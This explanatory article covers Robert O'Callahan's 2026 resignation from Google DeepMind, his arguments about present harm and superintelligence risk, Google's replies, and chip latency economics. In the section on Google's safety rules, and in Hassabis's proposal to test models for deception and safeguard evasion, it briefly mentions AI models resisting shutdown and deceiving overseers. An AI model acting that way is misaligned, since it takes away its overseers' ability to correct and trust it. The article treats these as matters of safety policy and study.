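# Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google DeepMind over the pace of AI progress

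## The resignation and the reasons O'Callahan gave

Robert O'Callahan is a software engineer in Auckland, New Zealand. In late September 2026 he resigned from Google DeepMind, the division of Google that develops its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and published his farewell email on his personal blog. His team was designing computer chips to make AI cheaper and faster. He had come to believe that the work would be bad for people because AI was already advancing too quickly. In a longer blog post he also argued that it is probably irresponsible to try to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks) in the near future, even though he does not think catastrophe is certain.

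Other employees of leading AI companies announced their resignations in the same month, mostly because they worried about what future AI systems might do. O'Callahan shared that worry, but his email was mainly about his own team's goal, which he objected to on the assumption that the team would achieve it.

### From Firefox to Google DeepMind

O'Callahan spent about two decades working on web browsers and on tools for finding bugs in software. He completed a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, according to his profile at the International Conference on Software Engineering, and then worked for three years at IBM Research on tools that analyse programs while they run. He also volunteered for Mozilla, the open-source project behind the Firefox browser. In 2005 he moved back to New Zealand to work on Firefox full time, at first for the software company Novell. In *Changes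 Afoot* (2006), he announced that he would switch to Mozilla, which had offered to support more developers in Auckland. He had long wanted to create the sort of jobs in New Zealand that would have lured him home. He worked mostly on layout and rendering, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, according to his guest biography on the podcast CppCast.

Programmers know O'Callahan best for rr, a debugger (a tool for finding out why a program fails) whose design he led in his last years at Mozilla. It helps with bugs that appear in some runs of a program and not in others because they depend on accidents of timing. O'Callahan wrote in *Auckland University rr Talk Next Week* (2015) that such bugs took up a lot of Mozilla developers' time, and that researchers understood the remedy in theory but few programmers had adopted it. The remedy is to record one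 failing run, including all input from outside the program, and then replay it exactly. A programmer can examine the same failure as often as necessary and step backwards from the crash towards its cause.

O'Callahan left Mozilla in March 2016. He wrote in *Leaving Mozilla* (2016) that he had worked on the web for sixteen years, eleven of them full time, and was "very tired of it". He also had more ideas for rr than he thought Mozilla should pay for. So he co-founded a company and, with Kyle Huey, built a new debugger. *Pernosco* (2018) describes how it analyses rr recordings on remote servers and shows the results on a web page. The debugger had customers, but not enough to support him indefinitely. In *The End Of The Runway* (2022), he announced that he would join Google's New Zealand office on 10 January 2022. Google wanted to start engineering work in Auckland and had made him an "incredibly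 attractive offer". O'Callahan (2024) thanked Google for also paying him to spend some of his time maintaining rr.

When the news site Business Insider reported O'Callahan's resignation, it could not confirm how long he had worked for Google. He had been there about four years and eight months, though it is unclear how much of that time he spent in DeepMind. He named his employer as Google in April 2023 and as Google DeepMind by November 2025. The change probably came between those dates, either because he moved or because Google reorganised.

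O'Callahan's unease about AI goes back to at least 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (2023), he stressed that he was not speaking for Google and said he was not confident the pause would happen. In *Not Joking About AI* (2025), he tried to work out why he kept laughing when he talked about AI's dangers. He guessed that he was trying to put other people at ease, and perhaps to avoid sounding like "a nut". He wrote that children might grow up to find no jobs, or that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, and called these "very serious possibilities".

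In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, O'Callahan (2025) wrote that AI "will most likely be disastrous for humanity" and that he considered resigning almost every day. He stayed for the time being because his work seemed quite far removed from improving AI's capabilities. In July 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in favour of limiting the speed of AI development, and explained why in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. His resignation in September did not come from a sudden change of mind about AI.

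O'Callahan is a Christian. The heading of his blog, *Eyes Above The Waves*, reads "Christian. Kiwi. Software guy." Two of his last posts before he resigned are meditations on the Lord's Prayer. In the November 2025 post, he wrote that he worked for Google DeepMind, expected AI to go badly, and believed Jesus rose from the dead. He supposed that this combination might make him unique and found it "awkward".

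### What cheaper AI with lower latency means

Explaining his objection to his team's work requires some technical terms. An AI model such as Google's Gemini consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Training sets the parameters. In its basic form, a computer runs an enormous quantity of text, images and other examples through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of processors running for weeks or months.

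Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The model's parameters no longer change, and the computer only passes the user's question through them. A single answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the company that runs the model pays for inference every time someone asks a question. When O'Callahan wrote about making AI cheaper, he probably meant mainly inference, because he mentioned latency alongside it.

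Latency is the delay between asking a model for output and receiving it. A language model usually writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the pieces before it, so the computer cannot produce the whole answer at once, however many processors it has. Somebody with a single question hardly notices a few seconds' delay. It matters much more for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, one step after another. An agent whose task takes 1,000 steps needs nearly three hours at ten seconds a step, but only about seventeen minutes at one second a step, which lets its user try several approaches in a morning.

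On any given chip, lowering cost tends to raise latency, and vice versa. To produce each piece of an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. An operator can save money by handling many users' requests in one batch, so that a single fetch serves all of them, but the users then wait longer. Reducing both cost and latency by a wide margin requires a more basic change, such as a smaller model, better software or a better chip.

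An AI chip is a processor designed specifically for training or running AI models. Most of its circuitry either multiplies large grids of numbers or quickly fetches those numbers from memory. Google has its own line of AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which are in short supply. The Decoder's article *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that limited access to TPUs frustrated many of DeepMind's researchers while Google's cloud business sold the chips to rivals such as Anthropic. A better chip from Google could therefore lower costs for competing companies too.

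Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, goes far beyond that. Companies that develop the most capable models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs, and several of them openly aim to build AGI or something stronger. A fast, cheap model that summarises a customer's email is neither AGI nor ASI. But the same kind of chip can run both that model and an experiment in AGI research, which is one reason it is hard to say what a chip designer is contributing to.

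### The last days of September

O'Callahan must have sent his resignation email on Friday 25 September 2026, although his blog lists the post "Goodbye Google", which opens with "Today I'm sending the following email", under Thursday 24 September. Business Insider reported that he sent the email to his colleagues on a Friday, and in a post about a walking holiday he recalled "the Friday I resigned from Google". He flew to Nelson for the holiday on the following Monday, and was writing on 7 October about the week before.

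The difference may be due to time zones. On 25 September Auckland was twelve hours ahead of UTC and nineteen hours ahead of California. Friday morning in Auckland was still Thursday in both, so a blog set to either time zone would show the earlier date. One of his later posts fits this guess, because it is dated Saturday 7 November but describes a Friday-to-Sunday walk that he had apparently just finished. He may instead have published the resignation post a day before he handed in his notice.

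He also announced the resignation on X, writing that his team was developing chips to make AI run faster and at lower cost, and that he thought AI was already moving too fast. Business Insider covered the resignation, and *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), a report on the large Chinese news site 凤凰网, retells its article in detail. When Business Insider asked O'Callahan for comment, he referred the reporter to his blog posts. Google declined to comment, so it has neither confirmed nor denied his description of the team's purpose.

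The news spread quickly. Fraga (2026), in *Pesquisador do Google DeepMind pede demissão*, reported it on a Brazilian site about Google products by 22:02 UTC on 25 September, and 凤凰网 published its version less than two and a half hours later. Fraga's headline calls O'Callahan a "pesquisador" (researcher), which is a little misleading. He has a research background, but he was not one of the scientists who train DeepMind's models or study their dangers. Of the two subjects of his complaint, he had more authority on his own team's aims, which he knew at first hand, than on superintelligence, where he was weighing other people's arguments, as any well-informed engineer might.

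The resignation surely drew attention partly because of its timing. On 9 September, Nolan (2026) had reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic, and that this time important members of staff who were staying had publicly agreed that AI companies might be racing towards catastrophe. About a week later, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* on two researchers who had left Google DeepMind. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, warned that AI's progress may be outrunning alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The other, Josh Engels, thought that advanced systems could do serious harm within five years. O'Callahan is also afraid of human extinction, as readers who saw his name alongside these would naturally have assumed, but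 very little of his email is about it.

### The email

O'Callahan began his farewell email by telling colleagues that the decision was not easy. He said he liked them and the place, and had enjoyed solving interesting problems for a generous salary. People say such things in farewell emails whether or not they are true, so they are weak evidence of how he felt. Still, they fit the rest of what he has written, and they make some other explanations for his departure less likely. The Decoder attributed DeepMind's loss of prominent researchers to scarce chips, a conflict of interest and Google's bureaucracy, but O'Callahan complained of none of these. Six weeks after he resigned, he went walking on Great Barrier Island with a group that included many former colleagues from the Auckland office, which does not suggest a quarrel.

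He then said the team's ultimate goal was to make AI much cheaper and cut its latency substantially. 凤凰网 does not name the chip or report whether it belonged to the TPU line, and there is no figure for the savings the team hoped for. It would matter a good deal whether the team aimed to cut the price of an answer by a tenth or by nine tenths, and whether the chip was to reach data centres in one year or in five. O'Callahan's own part in the project is also unclear. Software engineers on a chip project may write programs that simulate the chip before it exists, test the design, or translate AI models into instructions for it. In November 2025 O'Callahan had described his work as probably only improving AI's capacity, and doing so "over a relatively long timeline". Chip design would fit this description, since a new processor commonly takes years to reach customers, but he did not say at the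 time what the work was.

The rest of the email supports O'Callahan's judgement that much cheaper and faster AI would not be good for people at present. He limited this claim to the present and did not write that cheap AI is bad in itself. He could consistently welcome the same chip in a society that had had time to prepare for it.

The passages that 凤凰网 reports do not list the harms he had in mind, but his earlier writing gives some idea of them. In *Not Joking About AI*, he caught himself joking that AI is wrecking education but that this hardly matters because the children will have no jobs anyway. In November 2025 he described the threats he had been discussing with colleagues as "mass unemployment, human irrelevance, human extinction, stuff like that". Of these harms, unemployment and damage to schooling are the ones that could plausibly hurt people now and plausibly get worse if AI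 were cheaper, since employers and pupils would use it more. This is an inference from older posts, though, and he may have meant something broader.

The reason O'Callahan gave was his firm conviction that AI was progressing far too fast. Progress here can mean growth in what the best models can do, or the spread of AI into offices, schools and homes. Cheaper chips speed up the spread directly, because a task that was too expensive to hand to a model last year becomes worth handing over. They speed up the growth in abilities less directly, by letting researchers run more experiments for the same money. O'Callahan did not separate the two in the reported passages, but his claim about people at present seems to depend more on the spread.

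He added in parentheses that he also had doubts about where AI would end up. This is the only place in the reported passages of the email where he looked beyond the present, and he put it much more mildly than his complaint about speed.

Finally, O'Callahan cited his faith. He wrote that he could not shut his eyes to the effects of his work, because somebody who follows Jesus should not behave that way. The religious premise concerns his own conduct. He did not derive the harm from scripture, and his email did not rely on any Christian doctrine about machines or minds. Once he believed that the work did harm, he thought he was not free to ignore it, however pleasant the job. Plenty of people without any religion hold the same principle, but his faith seems to have given it more weight for him. In the November 2025 post, he had written that everyone at the company should weigh the good they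 do against their personal share of blame for speeding up AI, and that God certainly would.

### The longer post

O'Callahan discussed superintelligence at greater length in another post on the blog, which Business Insider quoted and 凤凰网 summarises without a title or a date. He began with other people's warnings, many of which he thought deserve to be taken seriously. He believed that employees who speak up inside technology companies are sincere, and he had seen no solid evidence that anyone was exaggerating the danger to push up a share price or burden competitors with regulation. He had made much the same point in July about "Pacing the Frontier", writing that "everyone I know who signed it is sincere".

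His testimony on this has some value because he knew some of the people concerned and gave up a very good salary, which someone merely helping to advertise his employer's products would be unlikely to do. Sincerity removes one reason for ignoring the warnings, but it doesn't show that they are right. Employees can also be honest about their fears while their company benefits from them, and O'Callahan could hardly have known what every marketing department was doing.

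He then turned to the risk of doom from ASI, which in these debates means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He does not put the probability at 100 per cent. He holds that the risk is real and its size uncertain, and he finds the uncertainty itself very alarming, presumably because the loss would be irreversible and nobody can rule out that the risk is large. People often treat such uncertainty as a reason for calm, or at least for waiting until more is known.

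O'Callahan then said that people are morally obliged to make enormous efforts to keep the risk as small as possible. He concluded that the risk is probably already high enough to make pursuing ASI in the near future inherently irresponsible. His "probably" applies to whether the risk has reached the level at which nobody should be building such a system. He showed no comparable doubt that such a level exists, or that going ahead above it would be wrong. By "inherently" he seems to mean that a laboratory can't make the project acceptable just by being more careful than its rivals, because attempting it at all under these conditions is wrong. Many people inside the frontier labs would disagree with that.

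The post is milder than what O'Callahan had written ten months earlier, in November 2025, when he expected AI to be disastrous "most likely". He may have grown more hopeful since then, but the two statements are compatible because they cover different outcomes. The disasters he described in November included mass unemployment and human irrelevance, either of which could happen without any deaths or superintelligence. Doom is a narrower outcome, so someone can think AI will probably go badly in some way and still be quite unsure whether it will end in extinction.

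### Present harm and future risk

O'Callahan thus gave two arguments, and the press coverage tended to run them together. The argument from present harm is mostly in the email. With its unstated step filled in, it goes roughly like this:

1. If the team succeeds, AI will be much cheaper and will respond much faster.
2. When AI is cheaper and faster, it spreads and improves more quickly.
3. It is already doing so more quickly than is good for people.
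4. So the team's success would be bad for people now.

He left the second step unstated, at least in the reported passages, and it is probably the least controversial. The argument depends mostly on the third step. A critic who thinks that people are coping well enough with AI, or that its benefits to them outweigh the disruption, will reject that step.

The argument from future risk is mostly in the longer post:

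1. Superintelligence might cause doom, and nobody knows how likely that is.
2. People have a duty to make great efforts to keep the chance of doom as low as they can.
3. The chance is probably so high at the moment that to build superintelligence soon would violate this duty.
4. So it is probably irresponsible to pursue superintelligence in the near future.

Neither argument depends on the other. If superintelligence were proved impossible or perfectly safe, the argument from future risk would fail. But a chip that made present-day AI ten times cheaper could still put people out of work faster than they can find something else to do, so O'Callahan would still have had his reason to leave the team. The argument from present harm would fail if cheap AI benefited everyone, with better medicine, better schools and no lasting unemployment, but that would be very little evidence about whether a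 future system far more capable than any person would stay under control.

The evidence for present harms also differs from the evidence for doom. Economists and teachers can look for harm to people now, and could in principle find little or none. There is no comparable record of doom to check, and by the time there was one, it would be too late to use it. Disagreements about future risk therefore tend to depend on how much people trust arguments and partial signs, and how much danger they are willing to impose on others while the question is undecided.

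The argument from present harm is a more direct reason for this resignation because it concerns what O'Callahan's team was making. The argument from future risk is against pursuing superintelligence, and a chip designer could accept it fully but reply that he is only making processors. It supports resigning only with a further premise, that cheaper chips help the people trying to build superintelligence. That premise is plausible. Laboratories now train models partly by letting them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the successful attempts. Each attempt requires inference, so cheaper inference also makes training cheaper. But it is hard to say how much one future chip would have helped, especially since its size, purpose and date are unknown.

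Somebody who accepted only one of the arguments would also object to different work. An engineer concerned only about present harm might refuse to work on cheap chips but see nothing wrong with a small, expensive research project on superintelligence that never affected the labour market. One who worried only about future risk might happily make translation or speech recognition cheaper, provided that the hardware was of no use for building anything stronger. O'Callahan accepted both arguments, and either engineer would probably have objected to his team's chips as he described them.

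The arguments are all about timing. O'Callahan objected to cheap AI for people now and to the pursuit of superintelligence in the near future, but he did not write that either must never happen. If AI advanced more slowly, workers and schools would have more time to adapt, and researchers would have more time to find out how large the risk of doom is and to reduce it. A team whose purpose is to make AI much cheaper and faster leaves less time for both, even if nobody on it is interested in superintelligence.

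## The case for building faster, cheaper and stronger AI

Google declined to comment on O'Callahan's resignation, so this section takes the company's case for work like his from what its leaders had already said about AI. Those leaders agree with him on some points.

### Health, science and the frontier

On 5 August 2026, seven weeks before O'Callahan resigned, Google changed the leadership of DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the laboratory, stopped running it and became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the changes in a memo to employees, and Hassabis added his own. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, they supported the same plan but stressed different parts of it.

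Hassabis wrote mostly about AI's purpose. He said he had always believed that "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health", and thought AI could best prove its value by helping to cure diseases such as cancer. He would therefore spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which he also leads. Pichai wrote more about competition, saying Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier".

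Neither memo explains why better medicine requires Google to stay at the frontier, but the likely reasoning is that a stronger general model should be a better research assistant, and the products Google builds on it pay for the research. A leading company also has some influence over how AGI turns out, which Pichai called "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity".

AlphaFold, Google's most famous scientific success, doesn't fit this reasoning very well. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it. But it is a specialised system, and someone could want more tools like it without wanting a faster race to build general-purpose models. O'Callahan could agree with Hassabis about health and still think Google was moving too fast.

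O'Callahan and Google's leaders would probably agree about what his team's chip was for. Hassabis told employees that Google was the only company with "the full stack", from infrastructure and cloud services to models and applications. Chips are at the bottom of this stack, so a cheaper and faster one helps everything above it. For instance, Google could serve more of the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users with the same number of processors. O'Callahan resigned because he expected the chip to have such effects, which Google's leaders see as a reason to build it.

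Kavukcuoglu put even more weight on speed. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he told employees that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that his primary focus was to deliver the planned Gemini models on the way to AGI. He said DeepMind had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". He had commercial reasons to hurry. According to a Reuters report on the website of the stock exchange Euronext, based partly on anonymous sources, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged DeepMind in April to move faster. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding.

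These memos are good evidence of what Google wants, but they were meant to encourage staff after a reshuffle, and none of the three men tried to show that going faster is safe.

### Manyika on jobs and access

James Manyika, a senior vice-president who runs Google's research and labs operations, came closest to giving a reply from the company on present harm. He studied the effects of automation at the consultancy McKinsey before he joined Google in 2022, so his views on the subject predate his interest in defending the company. The journalist Casey Newton interviewed him in May 2026 for Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*.

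Manyika mainly argues that automating tasks is much easier than automating jobs. McKinsey's research institute had estimated that AI could do about half of all work tasks but fully automate only about a tenth of occupations. Manyika said the share of tasks had since risen quickly, but he still put the share of occupations in which AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks at under 10 per cent. He said labour economists mostly disagree about whether that share will be nearer 2 or 3 per cent in the next decade or nearer 9 or 10.

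He attributed the gap to what he called weak links. Many tasks depend on one another, so the slowest one limits the whole job. Suppose an analyst spends six hours drafting a report and two hours agreeing its conclusions with a client. If AI makes the drafting instantaneous, the analyst still needs two hours with the client.

Manyika also expects new work to appear. He cited research by the economist David Autor and others that more than 60 per cent of today's jobs did not exist in 1945. Existing work can grow too, if people buy much more of something once it becomes cheaper. He thinks this is happening with software, and said demand for developers was rising. One well-known paper reported signs that AI had already cut hiring of young people. Manyika thought the decline began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and attributed most of it to other economic causes. Economists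 still dispute those figures. He offered to bet against anyone who predicts that AI will wipe out half of all jobs within two years.

This is a good argument against the prediction that whole occupations will soon vanish, but people can lose their jobs even if their occupation survives. The analyst in the example now produces four reports in the time that one used to take. Unless clients want four times as many, a firm with four analysts needs fewer of them, and if demand stays the same, it needs only one. Manyika answers that demand will grow, but he accepts that in some activities it won't. O'Callahan's complaint was about speed, and Autor's finding, which covers about eighty years, gives some reason to expect new jobs eventually, but not necessarily in time for the people who lose the old ones.

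Manyika recalled that competition from Chinese imports had cost the United States about four million jobs, a loss that looked modest in a large economy but "was everything" to the workers who lost them. He said the country had done far too little for those workers. He lies awake over how to support workers through such changes, he said, rather than over job losses themselves, at least for the next decade. He thus does not expect the mass unemployment that O'Callahan feared, but he accepts that rapid change can do lasting harm when institutions are unprepared for it.

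Manyika also made a case for cheap AI. When he co-chaired a United Nations advisory body on AI, members from poorer countries insisted that its list of risks include "missed use", the harm people suffer from lacking a useful technology. When judging an AI system, he asks "compared to what?" It may be worse than a leading oncologist, but many people live nowhere near an oncologist. He described Google's range of models, from the most capable to small ones that anyone can download, as partly an attempt to widen access. On this view, a chip that made AI much cheaper would most benefit the people who now have the least.

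Most of the benefits Manyika cited, however, come from specialised systems. He mentioned a study of more than 200,000 patients in Britain's National Health Service, in which AI helped find breast cancer earlier and more accurately, and a flood-forecasting service for areas where over two billion people live. The price of running a large language model probably matters little to either. It would matter more to someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice because no doctor is available, but Manyika defended that use mainly by comparison rather than with a study.

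His two arguments are also in some tension. If weak links keep even cheap AI from disrupting work quickly, they should also delay much of the good it could do. He admitted that the large productivity gains had not arrived yet either. A defender of the chip could reply that the benefits and harms reach people in different ways. A patient can ask a cheap model a question tonight, whereas an employer has to reorganise an office before replacing its staff. That seems to me the best reply to O'Callahan's claim about people at present, though it doesn't cover every harm he mentioned, since a pupil can also get a cheap model to do tonight's homework.

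### Google's rules for extreme risk

In April 2025, a group at Google DeepMind that included co-founder Shane Legg published a 145-page paper on AGI safety. Nolan (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* that the group thought it plausible that powerful AI systems would arrive by 2030, and that it gave risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm. The group did not explain how AGI might cause extinction.

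The researchers divided the dangers into four kinds. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Misalignment is when the system develops harmful behaviour that its makers did not intend. Mistakes are unexpected failures caused by flaws in design or training. Structural risks arise from conflicting incentives among companies, countries or several AI systems, so there may be no single culprit. DeepMind's strategy concentrated on preventing misuse and on spotting dangerous abilities early. A race in which every company goes faster than it would like is a structural risk, the hardest kind for one company to remove by testing its own models.

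Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter O'Callahan had signed in 2023, told Nolan that the effort was admirable but that "much more is needed". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, another non-profit, instead objected that AGI was too loosely defined to evaluate scientifically.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's working rules. Version 3.1, published on 17 April, was the newest of four versions on its *Frontier Safety* page in July. The rules depend on "critical capability levels", which Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) defines as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. One concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. DeepMind tests its models for early signs that they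 are approaching such a level and prepares safeguards. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must then approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before a broad release.

Google DeepMind (2025) said that it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed this addition and a stricter security standard, but found the new governance section thin and the company still mostly accountable to itself. ConductAtlas notes that Google acknowledges its security measures work fully only if the rest of the industry adopts similar ones.

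These rules assume that Google may keep building stronger models as long as it can find and reduce the dangers of each one. O'Callahan rejects that assumption for superintelligence in his argument from future risk. The rules hardly address his argument from present harm, because they concern the dangerous abilities of particular models, and a chip that makes every model cheaper gives none of them a new ability. His team could presumably have finished its work without reaching any of the levels at which DeepMind promises to take precautions.

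### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis is the Google leader whose views come closest to O'Callahan's. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, he predicted that AGI was probably only a few years away and might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He hoped for new drugs, clean energy and eventually an economy in which resources no longer limit progress. But he wrote that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He was confident that people could solve the technical problems if they gave themselves enough time, but said they were not currently doing so.

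His remedy is a new American standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry regulates itself under federal oversight. AI companies would pay most of the costs, and the board would include independent experts. The body would set benchmarks to identify frontier models, and would test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, for signs of deception, and for attempts to get around safeguards. Models below the frontier would be exempt. Companies would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

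Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the proposed watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. The proposal goes well beyond DeepMind's own rules, since outsiders would test models and could eventually keep them off the market. But Hassabis tied the tests to release, which leaves a large gap because a company can use an unreleased model internally to help build the next one.

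Hassabis therefore accepts much of the argument from future risk. He thinks the danger is real, nobody knows its size, and the race leaves too little time to deal with it. From similar premises, O'Callahan concluded that pursuing superintelligence soon is probably irresponsible, while Hassabis concluded that "cautious optimism is the sensible and correct strategy". Hassabis has more faith that researchers will solve the problems, and he considers the cures and abundance that a delay would postpone. He seems to weigh the danger against those benefits, whereas O'Callahan wrote of a duty to make the danger as small as possible.

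### Institutions as the bottleneck

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan do not work for a frontier lab, and their position is awkward for both O'Callahan and Google. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced STABL, a new non-profit research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the speed of that transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will.

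The idea goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Hassabis also compares AGI to electricity, but to stress how large its effects will be. Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same comparison to point out that factories took decades to make full use of electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

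Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Sceptics reply that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors think the sceptics are right about trials but give up too soon, and should ask how to test drugs faster without making testing less safe. If they are right, Google's claim that staying at the frontier serves human health is incomplete at best, because a better model or a cheaper chip would bring fewer cures than Hassabis hopes unless regulators and hospitals also change.

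Kapoor and his co-authors direct the same criticism at people who want to slow AI down. They write that some of the industry's strongest critics share its assumption that capabilities determine everything, and so treat slower progress as the main protection. Kapoor and his co-authors prefer a range of defences, and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think making each model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands cannot be enough.

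They are also less sure than many forecasters that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. This is some evidence against a sudden leap to superintelligence, but it covers only agents available by mid-2026, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

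This view weakens the second step of O'Callahan's argument from present harm, that AI spreads faster when it is cheaper and quicker. Hospitals and law firms may be slow to adopt AI for reasons other than cost. But O'Callahan could reply that if institutions can only change slowly, every increase in the speed of AI leaves them further behind, which is what he was worried about. Criminals can also use a cheap model for fraud without waiting for institutions to change, so cheaper AI would shorten the time available for building the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want.

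They agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and object only when people make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. O'Callahan doesn't seem to do that. Two weeks after he resigned, he wrote in a post on what New Zealand should do about AI that people often feel powerless about it but that there is "actually a lot we can do", both as individuals and as a country.

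## Whether cheaper and faster AI is good for people now

O'Callahan objected to a chip because he thought AI was already moving too fast for people. Whether he was right depends on how much a better chip speeds up AI and how faster AI affects people's lives. Engineers can answer the first question fairly well from how chips work, but economists have only begun to answer the second, and their early results are mixed.

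### How a chip limits the speed of an answer

A language model writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, using parameters called weights. A large model has too many weights to fit beside the circuits that do the arithmetic, so the chip has to read them from separate memory again for every token.

This makes latency fairly easy to estimate. If the chip reads W bytes of weights for each token, and its memory can deliver M bytes a second, then

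time per token ≈ W / M

Engineers call M the memory bandwidth. Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and runs on a chip with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. Each token takes 100 / 8,000 of a second, or 12.5 milliseconds. An agent that writes a million tokens during a long task needs 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours. Doubling the bandwidth halves that time, as does halving W, for instance by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight.

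The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights from memory. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so at one byte per weight, the model in the example needs 200 billion operations per token. A chip that can do 4 quadrillion operations a second finishes them in 0.05 milliseconds and then waits for the memory.

Batching uses this idle time. In the example, the chip could serve 250 users at once before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. If the chip costs 4 dollars an hour to rent, a million tokens cost about 14 dollars with a single user and less than 6 cents in a batch of 250.

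The example leaves out several factors that affect speed. Besides the weights, the chip has to read a separate store of working data for each user. This data grows with the length of the text, and users can't share it. Operators usually spread a large model over several chips, which adds up their bandwidth but requires them to exchange data constantly. An agent also spends time waiting for its tools, and a better AI chip won't shorten the wait if the agent has to run a program for an hour to see whether its changes worked.

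*Is a compute crunch coming?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, models a more realistic case, in which an open Chinese model called Kimi K2.6 runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The model has 500 gigabytes of weights and the rack has a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the rack could in theory serve about 870 users at once, and reading from memory for all of them would take only 50% longer than for one. Beyond that point arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, the rack reaches that point at 130 users.

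Speculative decoding is one way around the limit. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so reading the weights once can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimated that this triples the speed of generating text but raises the rack's total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prompt processing.

The group compared its calculations with 111 real test runs and found that chips achieved only about 30 per cent of their stated bandwidth, and that communication and scheduling added roughly 5 milliseconds to every token. On these figures, a token would take about 8 milliseconds with a hundred users on the rack, and doubling the bandwidth would save only about a fifth of that. Cutting latency substantially therefore requires improving the links between chips and the software that runs on them, as well as the memory. This may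 be one reason a chip project would employ a software expert like O'Callahan.

### How quickly AI is getting cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, a score of 75 per cent cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

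The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by about 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up.

These are the prices customers pay, which may differ from what the answers cost to produce. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline. The rate of decline also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Businesses that use AI for work usually also have to pay someone to check the results, so their total costs fall more slowly than the price of AI.

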